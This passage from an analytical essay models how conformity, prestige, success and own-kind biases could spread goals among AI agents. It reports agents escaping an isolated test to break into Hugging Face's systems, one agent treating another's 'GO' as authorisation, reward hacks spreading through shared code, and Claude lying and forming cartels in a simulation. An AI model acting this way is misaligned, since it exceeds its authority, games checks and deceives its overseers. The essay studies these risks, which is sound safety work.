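With group labels, an ally who gave the correct answer could increase conformity to the wrong one. Conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other. It fell from 7.6% to 5.2% when the majority came from the other group and the ally from the model's own. An ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference. The models may treat an answer from the other group as a reason to choose something else, even when they had just found that answer themselves.

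Without labels, reasoning before answering halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. On average, it also removed the harmful effect of an outside ally and roughly three quarters of the gap between groups. Soffer and colleagues overstate this result when they say that reasoning neutralised the group effects. Neither 8.1% nor 5.6% differs significantly from 6.7%, but they differ significantly from each other, and the gap between a model's own family and GPT was still 3.3 points. Reasoning also uses extra tokens, so an operator who cuts it to save money may bring the bias back.

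Another experiment separated own-kind bias from deference to a credential. The researchers labelled some peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited and told the model nothing about its own status. Conformity was 19.6% for a majority with the credential and 6.2% for one without. Telling the model that it had the same status as the majority raised these figures to 23.5% and 11.8%, so group membership had an effect on top of the credential. But a peer can claim the credential or group membership without the model being able to check. An attacker who wants to steer a group of agents benefits from such a false marker, unlike anyone in the coordination model.

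### Writing that reveals its author

Models can show this kind of favouritism without labels if they prefer the way other models write. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of texts describing the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The model had to recommend a product from its advertisement, a scientific paper from its abstract or a film from its plot summary, without being told who had written which text. Human judges chose between the same pairs. Since models and judges might both prefer a better text, the researchers measured bias as the difference between their choices.

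| Item | Models chose the GPT-4 text | People chose the GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

With texts by the older GPT-3.5, the gap was smaller for products (66% against 29%) and papers, and absent for films. Some models tended to choose whichever text came first. Since every pair appeared in both orders, this tendency pulls the results towards 50% and may hide part of the preference.

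The comparison used only 13 human judges, with six for each type of text. A published critique questioned both the judges and the datasets. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that the human texts were not amateur work, because sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and researchers put great effort into abstracts. This weakens the objection that the human writing was poor, but 13 people are still not a good sample of human taste. The models tested are also old by now.

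A preference for a style is technically a content bias, because the model responds to the text and may have no information about who wrote it. The effect on the spread of ideas is similar, since an unsigned note in a shared file can still benefit from the kind of author that wrote it. The preference in these experiments was for text by language models in general. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examined a narrower preference in recruitment, where applicants and employers may both use AI. According to the University of Maryland (2026), the study found that models that screen applicants may systematically prefer résumés that the same model generated.

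### Why three copies are not three witnesses

Favouring one's own kind is particularly risky when the sources are copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and that each of three peers is right 70% of the time. If the peers are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

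0.343/(0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93.

Now suppose that the three peers are copies that always give the same answer, and that answer is right 70% of the time. The second and third answers add no information to the first. An agent that treats the three answers as independent will be 93% confident when it should be 70% confident.

Real copies fall between these extremes, since they may have read different files and their outputs vary at random. Even partial dependence makes their agreement much less reliable. If the copies give one shared answer half the time and answer independently otherwise, the answer they agree on is right 76% of the time, compared with 70% if they always shared an answer and 93% if they were always independent.

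The error can also reverse a decision. Suppose that five agents are each right 70% of the time. Three are perfectly correlated copies that favour one answer, and two are independent outsiders that favour the other. Treating all five as independent gives the copies' answer a 70% chance of being right. Its actual chance is 30%, because the three copies provide only as much evidence as one agent. An agent with an own-kind bias would discount the outsiders further, although they are the peers who can give it new information. If the agent runs on the same model as the copies, it may well have reached their answer by itself, and their agreement then gives it no reason to be more confident.

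It can still make sense to prefer similar models. A copy that has found a good way to use a tool is a useful guide for an agent with the same strengths and weaknesses, for the same reason that the newcomer should copy people who can't digest milk. But the copy's agreement is much weaker evidence about facts that are the same for everyone.

Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees the other agents' answers. This prevents conformity from making their errors more alike, but copies of the same model can still share errors from their common training. An operator who wants independent judgments therefore also needs models that make different errors.

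### A goal at the border between families

These experiments measured answers to questions and choices between texts, so they don't show that agents prefer to adopt goals from their own kind. If agents did have this preference, a goal would spread faster within a model family than between families.

Suppose that two families of equal size work together and that each agent meets one random agent per round. An agent without the goal adopts it from a holder in its own family with probability s and from a holder in the other family with probability c. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each family that have the goal, then

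p₁′ = p₁ + (1−p₁)(sp₁ + cp₂)/2,

and the same formula with the shares exchanged gives p₂′. Start with 10% of the first family and nobody in the second. Without an own-kind bias, and with both probabilities at 0.2, the goal reaches 29% of the first family and 21% of the second after ten rounds. With s = 0.3 and c = 0.1, it reaches 34% and 15%.

Whether a goal survives can then depend on the make-up of the team. Suppose a fifth of the agents holding a goal lose it each round because their sessions end. In the mixed team, the number of agents holding a rare goal is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 each round, so the goal dies out. In a team drawn from one family, where agents meet only their own kind, the factor is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, so the goal spreads.

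An own-kind bias could also help two families keep different goals if agents followed majorities. In the conformist model with D = 0.5, two groups stay different only if fewer than about 7% of learners borrow from the other group. Suppose a source from an agent's own family has about 2.4 times as much influence on its goals as one from another family, the ratio Soffer's models showed for answers (16.4% against 6.9%). Borrowing then stays below 7% as long as fewer than about 15% of encounters are between families. Families that mix freely would still end up with the same goal. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio was measured on wrong answers to quiz questions and may not hold for goals.

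A goal can stay within one model family even without an own-kind bias. Models in that family may find the same aims appealing whoever proposes them, or may arrive at an aim independently. The test suggested for prestige bias, in which identical notes are credited to different sources, could distinguish these explanations if the notes named different model families. More agents should act on the aim when the note names their own family if they have an own-kind bias, but the named family should make no difference if they only share a liking for the aim.

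## Why AI agents would have these biases and whether capable ones would keep them

The simulated people in Henrich and Boyd's model inherited their conformist bias through genes, but real people may learn theirs. In *Who Knows? Metacognitive Social Learning Strategies* (2016), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that most such biases come from general learning processes that aren't specific to learning from others. A child who gets better results from copying adults than from copying toddlers will come to favour adults without needing an instinct to do so. Heyes distinguishes these habits from explicit rules about who knows best, such as "ask someone who has lived here for years", which people can teach one another.

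According to *The Evolution of Individual and Cultural Variation in Social Learning* (Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), individuals of the same species differ in how much and whom they copy, partly because of genes and early experience, and partly because they learn from their own results when copying works. People may also learn from others how much to copy, which could produce lasting differences between societies.

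AI agents have no genes, so these biases must come either from training or from an agent working out during a task that copying is sensible. Biases from training should vary between models and change with further training. The mixed results so far fit this. An expert label made GPT-4o-mini abandon more of its correct answers, but made Gemini 2.0 Flash abandon fewer.

### Human text and the pattern on the page

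A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In that text, patients believe doctors, doubters come to agree with the majority, and bad news spreads. A model that imitates this text could therefore learn any bias that people show in writing, including prestige, content and own-kind biases. The best evidence is for own-kind bias, which Hu and colleagues found in base models, before any training as assistants.

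An AI agent's bias can look human but work differently. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), people and two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options for 100 rounds. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose the risky option 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%, so both seemed to neglect the rare loss.

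The models and people made quite different choices from round to round. The models avoided the risky option immediately after a large loss and mostly returned to it one round later. People were most willing to take the risk three rounds after the loss, then grew more cautious again. Across four tasks, a rule that picks whichever option had the highest payoff in the previous round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. These agents were learning from their own results, not copying, but studies of copying could have the same problem. Agents and people might follow a majority equally often even if the agents respond only to the last message they read.

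A second possible source of these biases is a model's tendency to continue patterns in its context. After a page full of "R4", a model that predicts text well will give a high probability to another "R4", regardless of who wrote the earlier ones. If it gives each variant a probability equal to that variant's share of the context, the result is unbiased copying, much like that on the agents' wiki.

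The sampling temperature can turn this into conformist bias. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two variants, one of which has share p, the model picks that one with probability

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T)].

At T = 1, this equals p. At T = 0.5, a share of 60% becomes a probability of 69%, and 75% becomes 90%. The slope at an even split is 1/T, so T = 0.5 gives the same steepness as β = 2 in the opinion experiments. An operator who lowers the temperature to make agents more predictable could therefore also make them more conformist.

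Okawa found that higher temperatures weaken a consensus, which fits this account. But Horowitz and Plonsky found that temperatures from 0.2 to 2 made very little difference to their results, so temperature may matter much less in some tasks.

### Training to agree and training to take orders

Developers usually go on to train a model with rewards for answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, the model can learn to agree with its user, a tendency called sycophancy. A sycophantic model would defer to its user however many others disagree, so sycophancy is closer to prestige bias than to conformist bias. The model could also defer to other agents if their messages reach it in the same form as a user's. GPT-4o-mini readily dropped correct answers when an anonymous assistant merely disagreed, which is consistent with sycophancy,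 but comparing the model before and after this training would give better evidence.

Some developers also train models to work in teams, where an orchestrating agent divides a task among subagents. A subagent is useful only if it does the part it receives, so this training could teach deference to any agent that hands out work. Such deference would resemble submission to rank more than admiration for skill. The training also bears more directly on goals than the other sources of bias do, because the subagent practises taking its goals from another agent.

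In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to take a cybersecurity test in isolation exchanged messages through a shared software store and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (William Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI thinks subagent training "played an important role" in making its agents defer to one another.

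OpenAI's written accounts make a narrower claim. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident, but it attributes only the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training. The stronger claim may come from a conference talk by OpenAI researchers that Anderson also discusses.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* proposes that training reinforced unauthorised communication that agents had first improvised. OpenAI trains its models to launch a few subagents, give them tasks and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, an agent without the tool would leave a note in shared storage, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and infer that they could collaborate. In one training run behind the main model in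 the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

An agent can learn that other agents are useful contacts without learning to obey them, but one of OpenAI's examples does show something like obedience. An agent paused after reasoning that its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Subagent training would explain that reaction, but so would sycophancy or training on human text in which people follow urgent orders. OpenAI says it is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which could help whatever the cause.

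Training can also push agents in the opposite direction. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Anderson warns that pressure to resist exploitation may also tie agents more closely to their current goals and make them harder to correct. Training agents to defer less to other agents could therefore also make them less willing to accept an operator's changes.

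### What a rational agent would still copy

More capable agents might lose these biases, since they can better judge how reliable a source is and check more for themselves. Several earlier results support this: status had less effect on larger models, reasoning before answering halved conformity, and most of the strongest models resisted messages designed to spread.

An agent that weighs its sources rationally will still defer to some of them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and the sources make their errors independently. By Bayes' rule, each source multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by r/(1−r), where r is the probability that the source is right. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, which outweighs two opposing sources that are each right 70% of the time (5.4 together) but not three (12.7). The agent therefore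 has a success bias whenever past success indicates reliability. It would ignore a title that carries no information and would count three identical copies of a model as one source, so rational weighing removes some prestige and own-kind bias.

Bayesian reasoning does not remove conformist bias. Perreault, Moya and Boyd (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Evolution of Social Learning*, modelled learners who combine other people's behaviour with their own evidence in a single Bayesian calculation. In the model, natural selection favoured heavy reliance on others when the environment changed slowly or when a learner's own evidence was poor. The model also implied that conformist bias should be a universal feature of social learning.

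If each demonstrator in the three-demonstrator example is right 70% of the time and they split two to one, the odds are 7 to 3 that the majority is right. A learner whose own evidence is right 60% of the time should join the majority every time, whereas an unbiased copier would do so two times in three. If her own evidence is right 80% of the time, she should follow that instead. But if she sees nine demonstrators split six to three, the odds favour the majority by 12.7 to 1, and she should join it again. A learner with better evidence of her own should still follow a majority, but only one large enough to outweigh that evidence.

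These calculations assume that the demonstrators judged independently. They often didn't, because they had also been watching others. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, build on a standard model of this situation from 1992. Agents choose in turn between two options, A and B, one of which is right. Each has private evidence that is right with probability q and can see every earlier choice. If b is the probability that A is right, judging by the earlier choices alone, the agent's best rule is:

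- If b is between 1−q and q, follow the private evidence.
- If b is above q, choose A whatever the private evidence suggests.
- If b is below 1−q, choose B whatever the private evidence suggests.

Suppose q = 0.7 and both options start out equally likely. If the first agent chooses A, b rises to 0.7, and if the second also chooses A, b rises to 0.84. The third agent should then choose A even if its own evidence favours B. Since it would have chosen A in any case, its choice gives later agents no information, so b stays at 0.84 and they all choose A too. Economists call this an information cascade.

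When all agents are equally accurate, a cascade starts as soon as one option leads by two, however accurate they are. The chance that it settles on the wrong option is

(1−q)² / [q² + (1−q)²],

which is 31% for q = 0.6, 16% for q = 0.7 and 1% for q = 0.9. Making every agent more capable therefore makes the herd more likely to be right but no less of a herd.

An agent that is better informed than its predecessors can break a cascade. In the example, an agent with q = 0.9 would follow its own evidence because b is only 0.84. If it chose B, b would fall to 0.38 and later agents would start using their own evidence again, provided they knew that this agent was more accurate. The same logic allows a planner to manipulate agents. Arghal and colleagues find that a planner who wants agents to choose A will sometimes deliberately make their private evidence worse.

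### The price of checking

Actual agents may not weigh sources this carefully. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent repeatedly chose between two peers with unknown success rates. Agents settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it whether or not it was the better one. Settling this early risks choosing the worse peer. If one peer succeeds 80% of the time and the other 50%, an agent that tries each once and then commits to the one that did better, guessing if they tie, picks the worse peer 35% of the time. The paper's remedy is an algorithm that explicitly guides agents to explore, so better judgement may not require a more capable model.

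Even an agent that judges its sources well has to decide when to check them. Let V be the value of avoiding a wrong answer and c the cost of a check that always finds the right one. If a peer is right with probability r, checking is worthwhile only if

(1−r)V > c.

With V = 100, c = 5 and r = 0.9, the agent expects to lose 10 by copying and only 5 by checking, so it should check. Suppose the next generation of models halves the loss from checking to 2.5 and makes peers right 98% of the time. The expected loss from copying falls to 2, so the agent should stop checking. More capable agents could therefore copy one another more, with good reason, and they would check the remaining mistakes less often as those mistakes spread.

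The Hugging Face incident includes a case of an unchecked belief. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. To pass the test, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. One agent suggested a formula for generating the flags without using the flaw. Another agent extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched the formula's output.

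The agents also believed, from reading the benchmark's paper, that the grader would examine their records and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's grader did neither, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. But submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so this belief was much harder to test than the formula. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist, although the main model involved was highly capable.

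OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to take part in the message board. They may just have had more time to find it, so this doesn't contradict the experiments in which reasoning reduced conformity. But it does show that results from single questions may not carry over to long tasks.

### Copying a method and copying a goal

In the cascade model, the same option is right for everyone, so one agent's choice is evidence for the next. Methods often work like this, so a cheaper test that catches the same faults for one agent will probably do so for another. But the same goal usually isn't right for every agent. The cost-cutting colleague's success shows the bug-fixing agent how to save money, without being evidence that it should want to. An agent that reasoned well would copy successful agents' methods and keep its own goals, which would also protect it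 from goals that spread along with useful methods.

Most agents that joined the attack seem to have been looking for a means to achieve their goals. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
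| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that nearly all these agents saw the attack as a way to pass a test they already wanted to pass. The last two reasons are more likely to reflect adopted goals, although an agent might accept an assignment or help its peers because it expects something in return.

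The distinction between means and ends is harder to apply when an agent's own goal is vague. An agent told only to "help with the project" has to work out what its operator wants, and its colleagues may know more about that. A subagent is supposed to take its goal from the orchestrating agent. In both cases, another agent's aim can be evidence about what the agent is meant to pursue.

The cascade model can represent this if the unknown fact is what the operator wants and the agent's instructions are its private evidence. A clear instruction might give q = 0.99. Colleagues who are each right 70% of the time could not outweigh it by agreeing, because their cascade stops at b = 0.84. If everyone has only a vague instruction with q = 0.6, two agreeing colleagues bring b to 0.69, which is enough to outweigh an agent's own instruction. Vague instructions could become more common as agents become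 more capable, since operators are likely to trust capable agents with longer and more open-ended work.

This objection justifies looking to others for a goal, but not looking to the most successful or most popular agent. An agent can learn about the operator's wishes from a colleague that has, for example, received a more recent message from the operator. A colleague's skill at the work doesn't show that it has such information, and a popular agent's followers may have copied one another. An agent deciding whether to adopt a method needs to know whether the source is reliable, but for a goal it needs to know whether the source speaks for someone entitled to set it.

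The agent that obeyed "GO" went wrong on the second point. It understood its instructions and had already concluded that they didn't cover Hugging Face. The other agent may have been very reliable on how to break into servers, but it had no authority to extend the task, so a better estimate of its reliability would not have prevented the mistake.

Asking the operator would settle many such cases, and in ordinary use this takes little effort, but the agents in the incident had no obvious way to ask. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. One noticed that there was no user to notify.

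## Which goals each bias would favour

Each bias responds to a different feature of a goal, so populations that start with the same mix of goals could end up with quite different ones, depending on which bias is at work. The comparison here uses a hypothetical population of 1,000 AI agents that write software. In each round, new agents replace the old ones and take their goals from the agents whose work they read. The new agents can see which agents passed an automated test, but the test doesn't detect cheating. Seven in ten agents run on one model family and the rest on another.

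At the start, 850 agents aim to do their assigned task, as their developers intended. Another 50 aim to pass the test by any means, 50 aim to gather more computing resources, and 50 aim only to persuade other agents to adopt this same goal.

The table illustrates what would happen if the agents had only one bias. Nobody has measured these effects for these goals, and different starting conditions would change some of the answers.

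| Bias | Do the assigned task | Pass the test by any means | Gather more computing resources | Persuade others to share this goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist bias | Gains, because 85% already hold it | Shrinks, because it is rare | Shrinks, because it is rare | Shrinks, unless its holders write so much that it looks common |
| Success bias | Loses ground where honest work fails the test | Gains as long as the cheating goes unseen | Gains if extra computing raises scores | Shrinks, because persuading takes time from the work |
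| Prestige bias | Most likely to gain, because most influential agents hold it | Gains if high scores have won its holders a following | Gains if others admire the agents with the most computing | Gains if an influential agent takes it up |
| Content bias | Gains, because it fits the models' training and instructions | Shrinks if agents see it as cheating, gains if it comes with a good excuse | Gains, because it is easy to justify for almost any task | Shrinks once agents notice that it has no other purpose |
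| Own-kind bias | Changes little, because it is common in both families | Gains slightly if it began in the larger family | Gains slightly if it began in the larger family | Gains slightly if it began in the larger family |

### Success on a test that misses cheating

Success bias can spread cheating even if no agent sets out to imitate a cheat. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) make this argument about researchers in *The natural selection of bad science*, assuming only that publication strongly affects careers. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* explains that if successful researchers pass on their methods more than others do, and less rigorous methods produce more papers, methods get worse even though nobody changes their behaviour strategically.

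Something similar can happen among coding agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to trick the test program, for example by ending it with a success signal before it recorded any failures. They then gave these agents' passing submissions to other agents as references. In some experiments they repeated this in a chain, with each agent reading passing submissions from the one before. Sharing only passing submissions had the same effect as a success bias.

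Their set-up makes it possible to calculate when cheating grows. Suppose each agent reads k references. Let θ be the chance that it submits a cheat after reading exactly one cheating reference, and u the chance that it passes honestly after reading none. If cheats make up a small share x of the references, an agent reads one with probability of about kx. The next set of passing submissions then contains about kxθ cheats for every u honest solutions, so the share of cheats is multiplied by about

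kθ/u.

With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.8, the factor is 0.63 and cheating dies out. If the tasks are so hard that u is only 0.25, the factor is 2 and cheating doubles at each step. In the experiments, too, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheat had left. The goal of passing the test by any means therefore has its greatest advantage on tasks where honest work rarely succeeds.

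Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied the visible result directly. Agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and their instructions forbade cheating on it. When the team's record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, compared with 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Visible success increased copying, but most agents copied the cheat even without it, perhaps because they had no other way to pass. In both studies, agents copied a way of passing a test, which they could do without adopting a new aim.

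Agents that assign work can strengthen this effect. Hu and colleagues found that orchestrating agents could come to favour cheating agents when handing out tasks, even when the orchestrators did not cheat. The cheating agents would then produce more of the work that others read.

### Good reasons and frequent messages

More computing power is useful for almost any task, so an agent can recommend gathering it even in a note on another topic. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti, in a post written at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, suggest another reason this kind of goal might spread. An agent can copy a behaviour only if it could do something similar in its own situation. Agents that seek power keep more options open, so an observer is more likely to find something in their behaviour that it can copy. The post reports no experiment, and its argument has a gap because observers see only what an agent does, however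 many options it keeps open. The general usefulness of computing is a better reason to expect the goal to appeal to other agents.

Hu and colleagues found that, in chains of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, justifications for one cheat became more common and more persuasive from step to step. A content bias against cheating gives little protection if the code presents the cheat as a sensible precaution.

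The chain-letter goal has an advantage even without any bias, because its holders leave more notes. If each of its 50 holders leaves ten notes for every one that another agent leaves, they write 500 of the 1,450 notes. A newcomer that copies in proportion to what it reads then adopts the goal 34% of the time, even if it doesn't admire the holders or like what they say. Spreading the goal openly is also a weakness, since a short warning against requests to pass something on stopped this kind of message among Claude Haiku agents.

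### Family and following

Own-kind bias has a small effect by itself. If agents give three times as much weight to sources from their own family, newcomers copy each agent in the larger family 1.06 times per round on average, and each agent in the smaller family 0.85 times. A goal that starts with 5% of the whole population then settles at 5.6% if all its initial holders were in the larger family, and at 3.7% if all were in the smaller one. The bias mainly affects which family a goal is common in, which can matter if agents also follow local majorities.

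Prestige can change how common a goal is by much more, but in either direction. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) models learners who choose role models to copy, one after another. Each learner gives weight α to a potential role model's success and weight 1−α to the number of learners who have already chosen that role model. If only past choices count (α = 0), each role model attracts one learner on average, so no goal has a built-in advantage. But learners tend to copy the role models that earlier learners chose, so by chance a few role models end up with many followers.

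In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Egozi and Ram show that the shares of goals among N such learners fluctuate about as much as they would among αN + (1−α) learners without a prestige bias. For 1,000 agents and α = 0.01, that is about 11 learners. If 5% of the agents hold a goal, its share would typically change by about 6.6 percentage points in one round, compared with 0.7 points without the bias. By the same approximation, a goal that starts at 5% and has a success advantage of 0.2 takes over only about one time in five, but would almost always take over among 1,000 agents without the bias. Prestige bias therefore speeds up change and makes the outcome depend less on how well a goal's holders do.

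A large following reliably indicates skill only if learners have enough information about results. In an experiment reported in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, several participants with little skill gained significant prestige when information about payoffs was poor. Agents that read one another's notes without seeing any scores could also follow unskilled agents.

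### A goal that starts with 5% of the agents

The biases can have quite different effects when they act together. Take the goal of passing the test by any means, still held by 5% of the agents, and ignore the two other minority goals so that its only rival is the assigned task. The following assumptions define the example:

- The population is large enough for chance to average out, and every agent can learn from every other.
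- Better test scores give the goal a payoff advantage of 0.2, meaning that its share rises by 0.2p(1−p) per round if nothing else acts on it.
- Where agents are conformist, the strength of the bias is D = 0.5.
- Where the goal's holders have prestige, newcomers copy them ten times as often as other agents, but only in the first round.
- Agents copy goals as readily as they copy answers, and never lose a goal they have adopted except by copying someone else.

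All these numbers are illustrative, and the last assumption is particularly generous to the goal. With the payoff advantage and conformity together, the recursion is

p′ = p + p(1−p)[0.2 + 0.5(2p−1)],

which simplifies to p′ = p + p(1−p)(p−0.3). The goal therefore has a tipping point at 30%. In the prestigious round, its holders have a weight of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 0.95, so the goal's new share is 0.5/1.45, or 34.5%.

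| What acts on the goal | After one round | After three rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff advantage only | 6.0% | 8.4% | Passes half in the sixteenth round |
| Conformity only | 2.9% | 0.8% | Disappears |
| Payoff advantage and conformity | 3.8% | 2.1% | Disappears |
| One round of prestige, then unbiased copying | 34.5% | 34.5% | Stays there on average |
| One round of prestige, then conformity only | 34.5% | 26.9% | Disappears |
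| One round of prestige, then payoff advantage and conformity | 34.5% | 36.8% | Passes half in the ninth round |

In a conformist population, neither the payoff advantage nor the round of prestige-biased copying is enough by itself for the goal to spread, but together they are. The payoff advantage lowers the tipping point from 50% to 30%, but the goal starts far below that. One round of prestige-biased copying lifts the goal above 30%, though not to 50%. After that round, ordinary copying is enough to spread the goal, and it no longer needs influential supporters.

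Human innovations show a similar pattern. Henrich describes farmers in Iowa who took nine years to reach 20% adoption of hybrid maize and only six more to reach 99%. He attributes such slow starts to a weak conformist bias, which holds back a practice while it is rare. Governments sometimes pay people to adopt an innovation until 20% to 30% of potential adopters have it, after which it can spread without payments. Prestige can have the same effect as these payments. According to Henrich, a farming practice can spread rapidly where prestigious local people favour it and fail completely where they reject it.

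The example only just works, however. For the goal to rise from 5% to 30% in one round, newcomers must be at least 8.1 times as likely to copy an agent that holds it as one that doesn't. The goal also fails if agents respond to the payoff and the majority before they respond to prestige. It then falls to 3.8% before prestige raises it to only 28%, and it fades away.

A tenfold boost is also large compared with some effects measured in people. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) cites the Fijian study in which villagers were seven times as willing to learn about yams from someone they considered the best yam grower, but only two to three times as willing to learn about fishing or medicinal plants from that person. A goal unrelated to its holder's skill may get only the smaller boost. With a threefold boost, one round takes the goal from 5% to 14%, well short of the tipping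 point.

### Majorities after the reason has gone

Without conformity, a payoff advantage would eventually spread the goal to everyone, but adding conformity makes the takeover much harder to reverse. Suppose the goal has reached 90% when developers repair the test, so that cheating lowers scores and the payoff advantage becomes −0.2. Under success bias alone, the goal's share drops below half in the twelfth round after the repair. With conformity of D = 0.5 as well, the tipping point moves to 70%, so a goal held by 90% keeps spreading even though it now lowers its holders' scores.

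In the example with prestige, the goal passes 70% in the twelfth round. A repair before then would be enough to reverse the spread. After that, developers would also have to bring the goal's share below 70%, for example by replacing agents or removing the goal from their notes.

Conformity also protects good majorities. When 95% of agents aim to do their assigned task, it suppresses a cheating goal that success bias would have spread. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) combine payoff bias with weak conformity in a model of people who punish those who break a cooperative norm. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so people who copy only the most successful would tend to stop doing it. Even weak conformity can keep punishment going once it is common. Conformity can preserve a harmful norm in the same way, because it depends only on how many people hold the norm.

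A developer who made agents more conformist to protect their assigned goals would be taking a risk. Conformity would make it harder for rare bad goals to spread, but if a bad goal had already become common, it would also make it harder for a correction to spread from a few agents.

### Changing one assumption at a time

**Small isolated groups.** Suppose the 1,000 agents work in fifty teams of 20 that never read one another's work, and each team starts with one holder of the cheating goal. No holder has prestige. In one large population, the payoff advantage and conformity together would almost certainly eliminate the goal. In a team of 20, the goal occasionally passes the tipping point by luck, and it has roughly a 2% to 3% chance of taking over. It will therefore probably take over at least one of the fifty teams, although it can't spread to the others.

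How the holders are distributed across teams matters even more. If seven teams start with seven holders each, 35% of each of those teams already holds the goal, and it will tend to spread within them even without prestige bias. An operator who saw only that about 5% of all agents held the goal would miss this. Isolating teams keeps a goal from reaching other teams, but it also prevents the honest majority in those teams from correcting the team that holds it.

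Vaid compared two kinds of network in which 256 agents each saw the code of six neighbours. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, and 34% where the links were random. Closely knit groups may therefore slow the spread of cheating, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference, and none of its groups was fully isolated.

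Frequent memory resets can stop a goal from spreading. Suppose next that after every round 5% of the goal's holders lose it and return to their assigned task, which their instructions restate at the start of each session. The tipping point rises from 30% to 39%. The prestigious round now leaves the goal at 33%, below the tipping point, so it fades. In this example, losses of more than about 2% per round stop the goal. If more than 11% of holders lose it each round, it dies out whatever its starting share.

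Henrich and colleagues reached a similar result for people who copy a prestigious leader's cooperative behaviour. In their model, the spread of cooperation in a large group depends on the chance that two followers have both copied the leader, multiplied by the chance that what they copied lasts. If followers copy the leader half the time and half of what they copy lasts, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one eighth. If nothing lasts, cooperation can't spread in a large group, however much people defer to the leader at the time.

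Vaid's experiments suggest that resets also weaken copying among AI agents. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. A reset would protect less if the first agent had saved the goal itself as an instruction.

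The main example assumes that new adopters have no special influence, and the goal succeeds because the first round takes it far enough. With a smaller boost, the outcome depends on whether adopters gain prestige. If newcomers copy holders three times as often as they copy others, and adopters inherit this influence, the goal rises from 5% to 14% and then to 32%, passing the tipping point in two rounds. If only the original holders have this influence, the goal starts to shrink after the first round.

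Whether agents that adopt a goal also gain the influence of those they copied depends on the source of that influence. Agents that cheat successfully get high scores, so adopters can gain the same reputation along with the goal, but a label such as "specialist" or "more capable model" stays with the original agent. Goals that spread through labels should therefore stall more easily, unless the labelled agents remain in place. About 37% of the population holds the goal after three rounds if the original 50 holders are never replaced, keep the goal and their triple influence, and each count three times when newcomers judge what is common.

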